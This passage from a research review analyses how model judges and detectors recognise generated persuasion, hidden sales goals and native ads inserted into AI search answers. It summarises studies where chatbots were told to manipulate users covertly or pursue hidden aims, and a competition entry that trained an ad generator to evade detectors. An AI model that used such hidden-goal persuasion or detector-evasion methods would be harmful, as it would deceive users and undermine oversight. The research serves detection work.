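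The researchers found that messages for women were warmer and more emotional, and messages for men more direct and factual. The prompts in each pair differed only in the recipient's gender, so a detail unrelated to the requested persuasion can change which techniques a model uses. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, its average scores across the 19 categories had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 with GPT-4o's. People also confirmed the direction of the main differences, but they answered only two broad questions about each pair, because rating all 19 categories would have been too much work. Neither check shows that the judge scored any individual text correctly.

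When a text has more than two versions, the judge's choices can be combined into a single scale. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) built such a scale for exaggeration in machine-learning papers. A model wrote 30 abstracts from the same methods and results, each in the style of a different persona, such as a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" or the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each abstract had to stay within 15 words of the original abstract's length. GPT-4o then compared the abstracts in pairs and chose the one in each pair with the stronger claims.

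The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each persona A a strength π_A such that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If two personas have strengths of 3 and 1, the first should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons. Fitting the strengths to 8,700 comparisons put all 30 personas on one scale, from cautious to promotional. Human readers judged 69 of the comparisons, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority of readers on 88.4% of those.

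The same method could place a Persuaficial source text and its paraphrased, subtle and intensified versions on one scale. This would show whether the instructions produced the intended order, but not where on the scale persuasion begins.

### How far model judges agree with people

How well model judges agree with people depends mainly on what the models are asked. They do fairly well when asked to identify what is in a text. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), GPT-5.1 marked whether ChangeMyView replies appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Two people labelled 100 of the same replies and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.660. The model's kappa was 0.570 with one of them and 0.735 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

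High average agreement can hide techniques that a model labels poorly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compares GPT-4o's labels for rhetorical strategies in 300 sentences with the majority view of 9 to 11 people. They agreed 91.75% of the time, but mostly because both marked a strategy as absent. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62. It was 0.79 for Socratic questioning but only 0.24 for stories and metaphors, which were very rare. When GPT-4o labelled a sentence as emphasising unknowns, people disagreed half the time. A dataset builder who uses a model to verify technique labels should therefore measure its agreement with people separately for each technique.

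People disagree so much about which of two arguments is more persuasive that there is little for a model to match. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 9,702 judgements of which debater made the more persuasive arguments, and agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.188. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose the same argument in 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

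Pauli and colleagues' annotators reached 0.61 on a similar-sounding question, but they judged the language rather than the arguments, and the two texts in each pair had nearly the same content. Robinson and colleagues' readers compared excerpts from different debates, so their own views on the arguments could affect their answers. This is a reason to check rewrites against their sources rather than compare unrelated texts.

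Model judges can agree with people on such questions at least as often as people agree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested this by removing one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with the remaining people. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did. The model also agreed with the human majority on 72% of argument pairs, while two people agreed with each other on only 56%, but these two figures are not directly comparable because a majority vote is less erratic than a single person. *MA²P* (2026) found moderate agreement (weighted kappa of 0.549) between GPT-4o-mini and two students who compared persuasive replies. The students called more of the close pairs a tie than the model did.

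Models do worst at judging whether a text changed somebody's mind. Chen and colleagues gave eight models 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. In each pair, only one reply had won a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's view. The models judged each reply separately, in the role of the original poster. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Newer models have not solved the problem, since even GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, fell within these ranges.

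*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite, that a model judge's scores distinguished well between replies that earned a delta and those that did not. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Chen and colleagues required a yes-or-no answer, while the *Ψ-Bench* judge gave a score that only had to rank successful replies above unsuccessful ones. Chen and colleagues also compared replies to the same post, so recognising which posters were easy to persuade did not help the judge.

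The wording of the question also affected the errors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged replies as the original poster, it wrongly accepted failed replies in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected successful ones in 8.0%. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. The eight models also agreed with one another more than with people. A second model judge may make the same mistakes as the first, so it is weaker evidence than a second person.

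Checking labels with a model can also make a test set too easy for detectors. A researcher might have a model check the subtle rewrites, then remove every text it classifies as neutral. This would remove the neutral texts mislabelled as persuasive, but also the persuasive texts that are too subtle for the model. If the detectors under test are similar models, they would miss many of the same texts, so removing those texts would raise their scores.

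## How well detectors recognise each kind of generated persuasion

Zero-shot detectors recognise paraphrased persuasion about as well as the human originals. They recognise intensified and open-ended persuasion more easily, but miss far more of the subtle rewrites. Most of the evidence comes from Modzelewski and colleagues, who tested four detectors on every text in Persuaficial. They report only F1 scores, which can be fairly high even for a detector that labels nearly every text persuasive. Still, the scores are enough to work out roughly what each detector flagged.

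### The Persuaficial experiment

The detectors were the same four models that had written the texts: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained one passage, the Joint Research Centre's definition of persuasive text and the names of the six technique groups, and required a yes or no answer. It also instructed the model to be "very conservative" and to answer no whenever it was not fully sure. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to keep the answers consistent.

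Each detector classified the 500 non-persuasive human texts in each of the eight samples once, and the researchers reused those results in every test on that sample. Each test combined them with the detector's results on 500 persuasive texts, which were either the human originals or the output of one model using one method. The German sample is slightly unbalanced. Each sample had 17 persuasive sets and four detectors, which makes 68 tests per sample. Because a detector has the same number of false alarms in every test on a sample, its F1 changes only if it flags more or fewer of the persuasive texts.

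The table shows how far F1 rose or fell compared with human text. The first column gives the averages that Modzelewski and colleagues report across news, diplomats' posts and ChangeMyView replies. We calculated the averages in the other two columns from their rounded results for news alone.

| Method | English, all three sources | English news | News in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
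| Paraphrase | −0.67% | −2% | −1% |
| Subtle rewriting | −20.42% | −28.5% | −27% |
| Intensified rewriting | +5.33% | +8% | +10% |
| Open-ended generation | +9.75% | +14.5% | +17% |

In all 32 combinations of detector and sample, subtle rewriting lowered the score, and the intensified and open-ended texts raised it. The pattern in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian is similar to that in English news, so it doesn't seem to depend on the language. However, all the non-English texts come from the same news corpus, and nobody has checked whether the generated ones match their labels.

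The averages conceal very large differences between detectors and between sources. These are the F1 scores for one case where the method mattered a great deal and one where it hardly mattered:

| Persuasive texts | GPT-4.1 Mini on English news | Gemini 2.0 Flash on ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.740 | 0.667 |
| Paraphrased | 0.701 | 0.666 |
| Subtle | 0.403 | 0.629 |
| Intensified | 0.815 | 0.674 |
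| Open-ended | 0.896 | 0.677 |

We would need to know how many non-persuasive texts each detector flagged before safely concluding that Gemini is less sensitive to style (second row from the bottom) or much better than GPT-4.1 Mini at finding hidden persuasion ("subtle" row).

### Working out recall from the F1 scores

Let c be the number of persuasive texts that a detector catches and f its number of false alarms. With 500 persuasive texts, precision is c/(c + f) and recall is c/500, so

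F1 = 2c / (c + f + 500)

One score can't determine two unknowns, but the open-ended texts supply the missing information. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini scored exactly 0.8969 on the open-ended texts of three different generators. The simplest explanation is that it caught all 500 texts each time. In that case

f = 1000/0.8969 − 1000 ≈ 115

so the detector wrongly flagged about 115 of the 500 non-persuasive paragraphs, or 23%. Because f stays the same for all the other tests on this sample, we can now solve for c:

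c = F1 × (f + 500) / (2 − F1)

Recall was 72% for the human texts (c = 0.7398 × 615/1.2602 ≈ 361) and 29% for the subtle rewrites that GPT-4.1 Mini itself had written (c = 0.3837 × 615/1.6163 ≈ 146).

These are our estimates, because the paper doesn't report recall. But with 115 false alarms, each of this detector's other scores on English news also works out to almost exactly a whole number of texts, which would be unlikely if the assumption were wrong.

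The same calculation works for the other three detectors. In the table, the columns for generated text average over the four generators.

| Detector | False alarms | Human | Paraphrased | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 66% | 31% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 73% | 38% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 82% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
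| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 89% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

The detectors differ mostly in how readily they label a paragraph persuasive. On human text, recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by a similar margin for all four, 42 to 49 percentage points. Gemini catches more persuasive paragraphs than GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also flags nearly half of the non-persuasive ones.

GPT-4.1 Mini barely distinguishes subtle rewrites from ordinary non-persuasive paragraphs: it flags 31% of the rewrites and 23% of the ordinary paragraphs. Llama does little better. Gemma has the widest gap between the two rates, at 30 points, but Gemini has a slightly higher F1 on these texts (0.652 against 0.645) because it catches enough additional rewrites to outweigh its additional false alarms.

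The reported average F1 gain of 9.75% understates how easy the open-ended texts are to detect. On open-ended news, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose by 21% and Gemini's by only 7%, yet both caught nearly all of them. Gemini gained less because it had already caught 89% of the human texts and because its many false alarms limited its score. A test also can't show which detector is best if every detector reaches the maximum.

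*When Agents Persuade* (2026), which used a similar request, supports this finding. It reports that a trained propaganda detector flagged 99%, 77% and 99% of the propaganda articles written by three models.

### Differences between the generators

Some models follow the rewriting instructions more fully than others. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini as the detector caught 26% of Gemma's subtle rewrites and 93% of its intensified ones. It caught 29% of its own subtle rewrites and 76% of its own intensified ones. That 76% is only slightly above the 72% for human text, so GPT-4.1 Mini's "intensified" versions may not be much stronger than their sources. Gemma's subtle rewrites were also the hardest for this detector to catch in every other language, and in French and Italian it caught fewer than a quarter of them.

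Each model served as both writer and detector, but the results on English news show no advantage for models in recognising their own persuasion. Three of the four detectors caught the fewest of Gemma's subtle texts. Gemma did about equally poorly on its own subtle texts and GPT-4.1 Mini's, while GPT-4.1 Mini did worse on its own than on Llama's or Gemini's.

### The score for always answering "persuasive"

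When c = f = 500, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 by the formula above. None of the four detectors averaged an F1 that high across the generators on subtle rewrites of English news, but all four flagged the rewrites more often than the non-persuasive paragraphs.

On the human texts in the German sample, GPT-4.1 Mini caught about 63% of the persuasive paragraphs and wrongly flagged only 17% of the others, by the same calculation as before. Yet its F1 score was 0.720, slightly below the 0.734 it would have got by always answering "persuasive". That baseline is high because the sample has 580 persuasive texts and 420 others.

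On ChangeMyView, by contrast, scores near 0.667 do come from detectors that can't separate the classes. Gemini's F1 of 0.6770 on open-ended texts implies about 477 false alarms among the 500 non-persuasive replies. The table gives the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged, again by our calculation.

| Detector | Replies labelled non-persuasive | Persuasive human replies | Subtle rewrites |
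|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 93% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 98% | 90% |

All four detectors flagged the two kinds of human reply at nearly the same rate. This fits the earlier suspicion that the "non-persuasive" replies are arguments that failed to win a delta. If so, many of the apparent false alarms are probably correct detections of mislabelled replies.

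The detectors also flagged the subtle rewrites less often than the replies labelled non-persuasive. So subtle rewriting does affect detection of this forum's texts, clearly so for GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama. But the effect barely changes F1 for Gemini and Gemma, and the small changes in their ChangeMyView scores lower the English averages. The results for diplomats' posts lie between the two extremes, with Gemini flagging about 302 of the 500 posts that annotators had not marked as propaganda.

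### Why detectors miss subtle rewrites

Low recall on subtle rewrites could mean that the persuasion is well hidden or that little of it is left. Persuaficial can't fully separate these explanations.

The detector prompt makes a "no" more likely for both. A model that notices a slight slant but isn't certain is following its instructions if it answers "no". This matches the SemEval rule for human annotators, so the prompt is reasonable for the human half of the data. It suits the generated half less well, because doubtful texts there still count as persuasive.

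A prompt that encouraged detectors to flag more texts would presumably raise recall on subtle texts but also produce more false alarms. Comparing the four detectors gives some idea of this tradeoff. Gemini's recall on subtle news was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 Mini's, and its false alarm rate on neutral paragraphs was 23 points higher. The researchers used only one prompt, so we can't tell how much of that difference rewording the prompt would reproduce within a single model.

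Outright labelling errors explain only a small part of the misses, since they affect about 9% of the subtle rewrites even on the pessimistic estimate from the human check. But the annotators in that check accepted a text if it contained even one technique, while the detectors were instructed to be conservative, so many texts could meet the annotators' standard but not the detectors'.

Experiments on sales conversations suggest that a model persuades less when told to hide its aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

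| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Model told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, and it is zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Telling the models to be subtle roughly halved this score and removed about half of their advantage over the search page, but their texts still had a considerable effect.

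Salvi and colleagues traced much of the lost effect to things the models did less often, such as tailoring their descriptions to the customer and giving rival books dull, perfunctory descriptions. Dull descriptions are hard for any detector that reads one passage at a time to recognise as persuasion, because they contain no persuasive language and help to sell another book only when the customer reads the two descriptions together.

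*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a similar weakening in the replies of openly available models acting as sales assistants. With an open instruction, 54.1% of replies pushed the customer, compared with 26.2% when the instruction told the models to keep their goal hidden. The share was 21.4% with a version that also demanded plain facts in a calm, neutral tone, and 41.6% with one that asked for the manner of a caring friend. A researcher who labelled every reply "manipulative" because of its instruction would mislabel most of the hidden-goal replies.

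Persuaficial's subtle rewrites start from persuasive passages and must keep every technique, so they probably lose less of their persuasion than these replies do. It would help here too to have annotators label the texts blind under the SemEval rules, because the share of rewrites they left unmarked would be a fair estimate of how many of the detectors' "misses" were correct.

### Why open-ended text is hardest in misinformation research

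Open-ended generation gave nearly the opposite result in the study that inspired Persuaficial. Chen and Shu asked ten people recruited through an online marketplace to label news items as factual or not, going only by their own impression. All the items were false. The readers spotted 40.7% of those written by people and 21.4% of those that ChatGPT had expanded from a false opening. All ten did worse on the expanded items.

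The next table compares these results with GPT-4's on the same kind of political news and with GPT-4.1 Mini's recall on Persuaficial's English news. The rewriting instruction was to use a calm and convincing style in the first two columns and subtle persuasion in the third.

| Text | False items that people spotted | False items that GPT-4 spotted | Persuasive texts that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
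| Human | 40.7% | 48.6% | 72% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% | 66% |
| Rewritten | 24.2% | 34.8% | 31% |
| Open-ended | 21.4% | 22.0% | 100% |

The three columns show the same pattern in every row except the last. Paraphrasing a text has little effect on detection, while rewriting it in a calmer tone makes both falsehood and persuasion harder to detect.

The disagreement about open-ended text makes sense because some detectors are built to identify persuasion and others to identify false claims. Persuasion is in the wording, so a model writing with few constraints makes it easier to detect by adding commands, loaded adjectives and appeals. Whether a claim is true usually depends on facts outside the text. When a model expands a false sentence into a news report, the dates, officials and procedure it adds make the report look more like real news without exposing the falsehood.

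The prompts also contributed to the reversal, since only Modzelewski and colleagues asked for persuasion. If they had asked for news, as Chen and Shu did, their open-ended texts would probably have been harder to flag. Running a persuasion detector on Chen and Shu's articles would show how much of the reversal comes from the prompt. Some of those articles, such as the enthusiastic one about horse meat, would surely be easy to flag as persuasive, even though readers struggled to tell they were false.

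The clearest example of poor detection is news that ChatGPT made up when asked simply for "a piece of news". People identified 9.6% of these items as false, and GPT-4 identified 10%. Only the names, dates and figures were wrong, and the items had no slant to notice.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) supports this explanation with an initial test of language models as judges. On factual questions, the judges were generally good at noticing when another model was manipulating somebody if they could see the documents behind the correct answer, but they could not do it without those documents. They also did well on questions of attitude, which have no correct answer to look up.

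Chen and Shu's low absolute rates may not be reliable, because their test included no true items. A reader who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, while readers who expected a mixture of true and false news would have marked many items as factual regardless of their content. The comparison between human-written and generated items still holds, since the same people read both in a shuffled order. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) included legitimate content as well as fake. People correctly judged 75.1% of the fake items written by language models and 65.8% of the legitimate ones.

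GPT-4's results also varied with the subject. On COVID-19 misinformation, it spotted 52.7% of the human items and 27.5% of the open-ended ones, a drop similar to that in political news. On celebrity gossip, it spotted only 3.8% of the human items and 5.1% of the open-ended ones, so its detection rate had little room to fall. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering raised most of its scores. For political news, they rose to 62.6% on human items and 41.6% on open-ended ones, so it still spotted the human items more often.

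Paraphrasing seems to affect detection more in some later work on false news. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) tests 17 detectors and finds that they are generally worse at detecting paraphrased fake news than the human-written originals. Results were mixed on LIAR, a collection of short political statements, where several detectors did worse on the human versions.

### Newer models and different questions

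Nobody appears to have repeated the Persuaficial experiment with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), which tests whether language models notice manipulation in a chatbot's replies. The researchers had two small models answer 4,000 prompts and, in half of the cases, told them to pursue one of ten hidden aims. Several of these aims overlap with persuasion techniques, such as claiming false expertise, inventing a consensus, playing on emotions and promoting a product, but others, such as writing insecure code, do not.

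The judges then answered either a specific question, which described the kind of manipulation to look for, or a general one, which asked only whether the reply was manipulative. The general question is closer to what Persuaficial's detectors had to do.

| Judge | F1, specific question | F1, general question | Missed, general | Wrongly flagged, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 20% | 19% |
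| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 2% | 66% |

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't reliably detect more, and the figures for the general question support this. However, GPT-5.4's lower F1 doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4.1. With 27% misses and 10% false alarms on a balanced set, GPT-5.4 got about 81.5% of its answers right, compared with about 80.5% for GPT-4.1. Its F1 was lower because it flagged fewer replies. Claude Opus 4 matched GPT-5.4's F1 but wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless replies.

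The wording of the question mattered more than the choice between the two GPT models. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the definitions of all ten aims at once, it missed only 9% of the manipulative replies but wrongly flagged 29% of the others. Persuaficial's prompt names six groups of technique without defining them, so adding definitions might help detectors catch subtle rewrites but might also cause more false alarms.

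False alarms matter more outside a balanced test. If p is the share of texts that are persuasive, then

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Srivastav and colleagues use this formula to show how quickly precision falls when manipulation is rare. GPT-4.1 Mini's results on English news can serve as an example. If 50 of 1,000 paragraphs were persuasive, the detector would wrongly flag about 219 of the other 950. If people wrote the persuasive paragraphs, it would catch 36 of them, and 14% of its flags would be correct. If a model had rewritten them to be subtle, it would catch about 16, and 7% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged paragraphs at random, 5% of its flags would be correct. Persuasion is much more common in opinion columns and partisan news than in this example, so the detector would be more useful there.

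### Trained detectors

Modzelewski and colleagues tested no trained detectors. On familiar material a trained detector might have done better than the zero-shot ones, as it did on PTC in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*

The choice of training examples seems to be decisive for detecting hidden persuasion. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a detector trained on replies that pushed the customer openly had an AUC of 61.2% on replies with a hidden goal, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on hidden-goal replies, it reached 95.5%. A small model could therefore learn to tell hidden-goal replies from harmless ones, though examples of open selling were poor training for this. On two related tasks in the same study, hidden-goal replies were still harder to detect than open ones, even when the detector had trained on the same kind of reply (86.3% and 80.5%, against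 92.6% and 88.9%).

If Persuaficial's subtle rewrites behave the same way, a detector trained on some of them might catch many that the zero-shot detectors missed. But a high score might only mean that the detector had learned to spot machine writing.

A detector that succeeds on one kind of text may also fail on another. Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their manipulative replies, then tested them on replies with the same hidden aims but new topics. F1 fell below 0.15 for several of the ten aims. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary with the manipulative ones.

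## Training detectors on simulated conversations and generated advertisements

Detectors trained on inserted news propaganda learned from model-written articles but had to work on human-written ones. A detector that monitors a chatbot or blocks advertisements in AI-written search answers has an easier task, because the persuasive text it has to catch is also written by a model. Generated training data still matches this text only partly, because a company's chatbot may use a different model and different instructions, and it talks to real people rather than simulated ones.

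### Conversations with a scripted outcome

To simulate a conversation, researchers can have one model play the persuader and another the listener. The listener's instructions determine in advance whether the persuader will succeed, and that outcome is used as the label.

For *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate simulated conversations as training data. They generated about 100 conversations for each label, varying the topic, the speakers' relationship and the speakers' personalities. For example, a persuader might rely on data, or a listener might resist change.

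In one example, a teacher wants a school principal to adopt a new teaching method. The principal is told to start out sceptical, to become increasingly convinced, and not to reveal a decision before the fourth reply. In that reply he says he is "feeling more optimistic" and wants to discuss the next steps. He never plainly agrees, but the conversation counts as a success because that was the outcome set in the instructions.

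Jaipersaud and colleagues used these conversations to train linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They ran each conversation through Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. If h is the list of activations at the end of a turn, a yes-or-no probe computes

p(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

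Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, not Llama, so a small dataset can be enough. Once trained, the probe can give a new probability after every turn.

### What the probe learned

Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probe on two sources outside its training data. One was DailyPersuasion, a set of conversations generated by GPT-4. On a balanced sample, the probe perfectly separated successful persuasion attempts from failed ones at the second-last turn. Listeners in these conversations usually decide in the last turn or two, as in the training data.

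The other source was PersuasionForGood, in which one person asks another to donate part of their pay for the study to a children's charity. The probe worked best at turns 8, 10 and 12 of about 20, when people typically said whether they would give. It did worse during the greetings and goodbyes. In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose when the two wished each other a good day. The probe had evidently learned to associate friendliness with agreement.

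Most of the original human conversations ended in a donation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more failures for the test set. Some negatives were therefore machine-written while the positives were human-written, which could have made the two easier to tell apart. Asking Llama directly whether the listener was persuaded gave nearly the same peak performance as the probe, so the probe's clearest advantage was speed.

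More importantly, the label records whether the listener agreed, as a delta does on ChangeMyView, so both classes contain persuasive text. To train a detector of persuasive text, researchers would also need conversations in which nobody tries to persuade anyone.

Another probe comes closer to recognising technique, by classifying appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility. Human labels were of little use for testing it, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on the strategies with a kappa of only 0.33. Jaipersaud and colleagues instead measured how closely the probe's mix of strategies matched that of GPT-4.1 Nano. The probe matched it more closely than Llama's direct answers did, but GPT-4.1 Nano may itself be wrong.

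### Chatbots told to manipulate, persuade or help

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) did include conversations without a persuader, and people labeled the results. A single model wrote both sides of each conversation from a prompt that specified a situation, the possible outcomes, which one the chatbot should push for and how it should behave. In one prompt, an assistant helps a family through airport security and has to sell them a paid fast pass by making them feel guilty.

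The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They instructed the chatbot to use one of seven manipulation tactics, to be persuasive by any means, or simply to be helpful. Seven paid annotators rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative and that it used each tactic.

| Chatbot's instruction | Conversations that annotators found manipulative |
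|---|---|
| Use a named manipulation tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

By these annotators' standard, anyone who used the "persuasive" conversations as examples of honest persuasion would therefore mislabel about three quarters of them. The share might be lower in other settings, because the researchers had asked for outcomes suited to manipulation, such as premium upgrades.

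Annotators found gaslighting, the most common tactic, in 56% of the "persuasive" conversations. It was defined as making somebody doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A good counterargument can also make somebody doubt their judgement, and annotators often disagreed about this tactic (alpha was 0.38, against 0.61 for manipulation in general), so the 56% is less certain than the 75%.

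Contro and colleagues trained several small detectors on the human labels. The best used BERT to encode each sentence and a second small network to read the sentences in order. Its average F1 over the eight labels was 0.61, almost the same as the 0.62 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best zero-shot detector. The averages hide large differences between the two:

| Label | Small trained detector, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
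|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Gaslighting | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Negging (undermining self-esteem) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Peer pressure | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The trained detector did better on five of the seven tactics, but it tended to report either no tactics or all of them. It may have been responding to a generally manipulative tone, which often gives the right answer because the tactics overlap.

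Gemini was clearly better than the trained detector at the simpler task of judging whether a conversation was manipulative at all. The trained detector had an F1 of 0.81, but a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.80, because roughly two thirds of the conversations were manipulative. The trained detector did have some skill, since its precision was 0.79 and the program's would be about 0.67.

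Contro and colleagues used cross-validation within the one dataset, with all three generators represented in every part, so they did not test on an unseen source. The trained detector might do worse on another company's chatbot, and the dataset has no conversations with real users.

Deol, Contro and Brandao, in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, narrowed the task to sales. They had a language model generate 630 conversations, varying the customer's age group, the product and the sales tactic, and trained detectors to distinguish recommendations the user had asked for from unsolicited ones. The same sentence about a phone can be either, depending on what the user said.

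### Inserting an advertisement into a search answer

Search engines increasingly use a language model to write an answer from the web pages they find. Traditional results pages show advertisements separately from the other results, but a model can blend them into its answer. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) points out that search companies have a reason to make advertisements harder to distinguish from other content, because advertisers pay only for clicks.

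Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, built the first Webis dataset of such advertisements to train blockers for them:

1. They sent 4,868 commercial search queries to YouChat and Microsoft Copilot and kept 11,303 answers.
2. GPT-4 suggested products and brands for each of ten topics, along with the qualities to advertise. The researchers checked and expanded the lists.
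3. GPT-4 and the researchers selected two products that suited each query.
4. GPT-4 worked a product and its qualities into the answer.
5. The researchers kept the result only if a single sentence had changed.

This left 6,041 answers with an advertisement. A later version of the dataset also allows longer insertions. In an example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. After three suggestions, the altered answer includes a question about whether the user would also like cold brew on the go, followed by praise for a particular company's tea bottle.

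The original answer and the altered one share the same query, the same subject and most of their words, so a detector trained on both can't separate them by topic. Schmidt and colleagues also trained on matched sentences. Each positive example was the advertising sentence with one of its neighbours, and its negative was the original sentence with the same neighbour.

The match is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote the advertising sentence, while Copilot or YouChat wrote the one it replaced. When a product didn't fit the answer, GPT-4 often introduced it with a stock phrase. "For those who" occurred 399 times, and the detectors learned to use such phrases as a shortcut.

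### High scores on familiar advertisements

Schmidt and colleagues trained two detectors. The better one, based on a small language model called MPNet, had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on a mixture of topics, compared with 0.48 and 0.77 for zero-shot GPT-4. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, MPNet's recall stayed at 0.93 or above, but its precision fell to 0.84 for holidays. GPT-4 had still written the advertisements for these topics in the same way as the ones used in training.

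GPT-4's low precision was partly due to inaccurate labels. Three annotators reviewed 50 answers that GPT-4 had flagged but that were labelled ad-free, without knowing which answers these were, and the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 26 of them. Some of the original answers already used advertising language, probably because their sources included company websites. But GPT-4 also made real errors, since the annotators recognised 47 of 50 advertisements that it had missed.

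### Improving the generator and the detector in turn

Touché is a yearly competition on programs that analyse or produce arguments. Its 2025 edition included a task in which teams wrote programs to insert advertisements and programs to detect them. The inserted advertisements should be "difficult to detect", according to Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of Touché 2025* that four teams took part.

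*TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes using an advertisement generator and a detector to improve each other. The team first trained DeBERTa as a detector on the 2024 Webis data. It correctly classified about 98% of the held-out Webis answers, but caught only about 35% of the advertisements inserted by the team's own generator, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model prompted to use various marketing styles.

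The team then generated new training data in two ways. First, they had five models insert advertisements without specifying a product. Second, they chose real products from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write both an indirect advertisement and a neutral description of each. Because both texts in a pair came from the same model and covered the same product, a detector could not separate them by author or subject.

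Their chosen detector trained on all of this data, in an order based on how difficult each example had been for an earlier detector. It caught about 92% of the generator's advertisements. However, Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the five models used to write the training examples, so the test prompts were new but the detector had already trained on text from that model.

Next, the team used this detector to improve the generator. One method was to generate ten versions of each answer and keep the one the detector rated least like an advertisement. The other was to generate five versions, select the least detectable, and train the generator to write more like it. The table shows the percentage of advertisements that three of the team's detectors caught.

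| Generator | Detector trained on Webis only | Detector trained on simple generated advertisements | Chosen detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 35% | 87% | 92% |
| Best of ten versions | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Trained to avoid detection | 19% | 66% | 62% |

Training also made the generator better at evading detectors that had not guided it. For example, the Webis-only detector's catch rate fell from 35% to 19%. Kim and colleagues did not train a detector on these evasive advertisements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector could have learned to catch them.

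More varied training data did not always help. A detector trained on advertisements from twelve different prompts caught 74% of those written by the prompt-only generator, while one trained on advertisements from a single prompt caught 87%.

### Results in the 2025 competition

The competition gave the team a more independent test, because the organisers used a detector for the generator task that the teams could not see. It caught 86% of the advertisements from the team's best-of-ten method, compared with 99.6% for the organisers' basic generator and 72% for the winning entry. The method had cut the detection rate of the team's own detector to about 50%, which means that much of the method's advantage came from weaknesses specific to that detector.

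The detection task was also much harder than the Webis data had suggested. These are some of the results that Kim and colleagues reproduce:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
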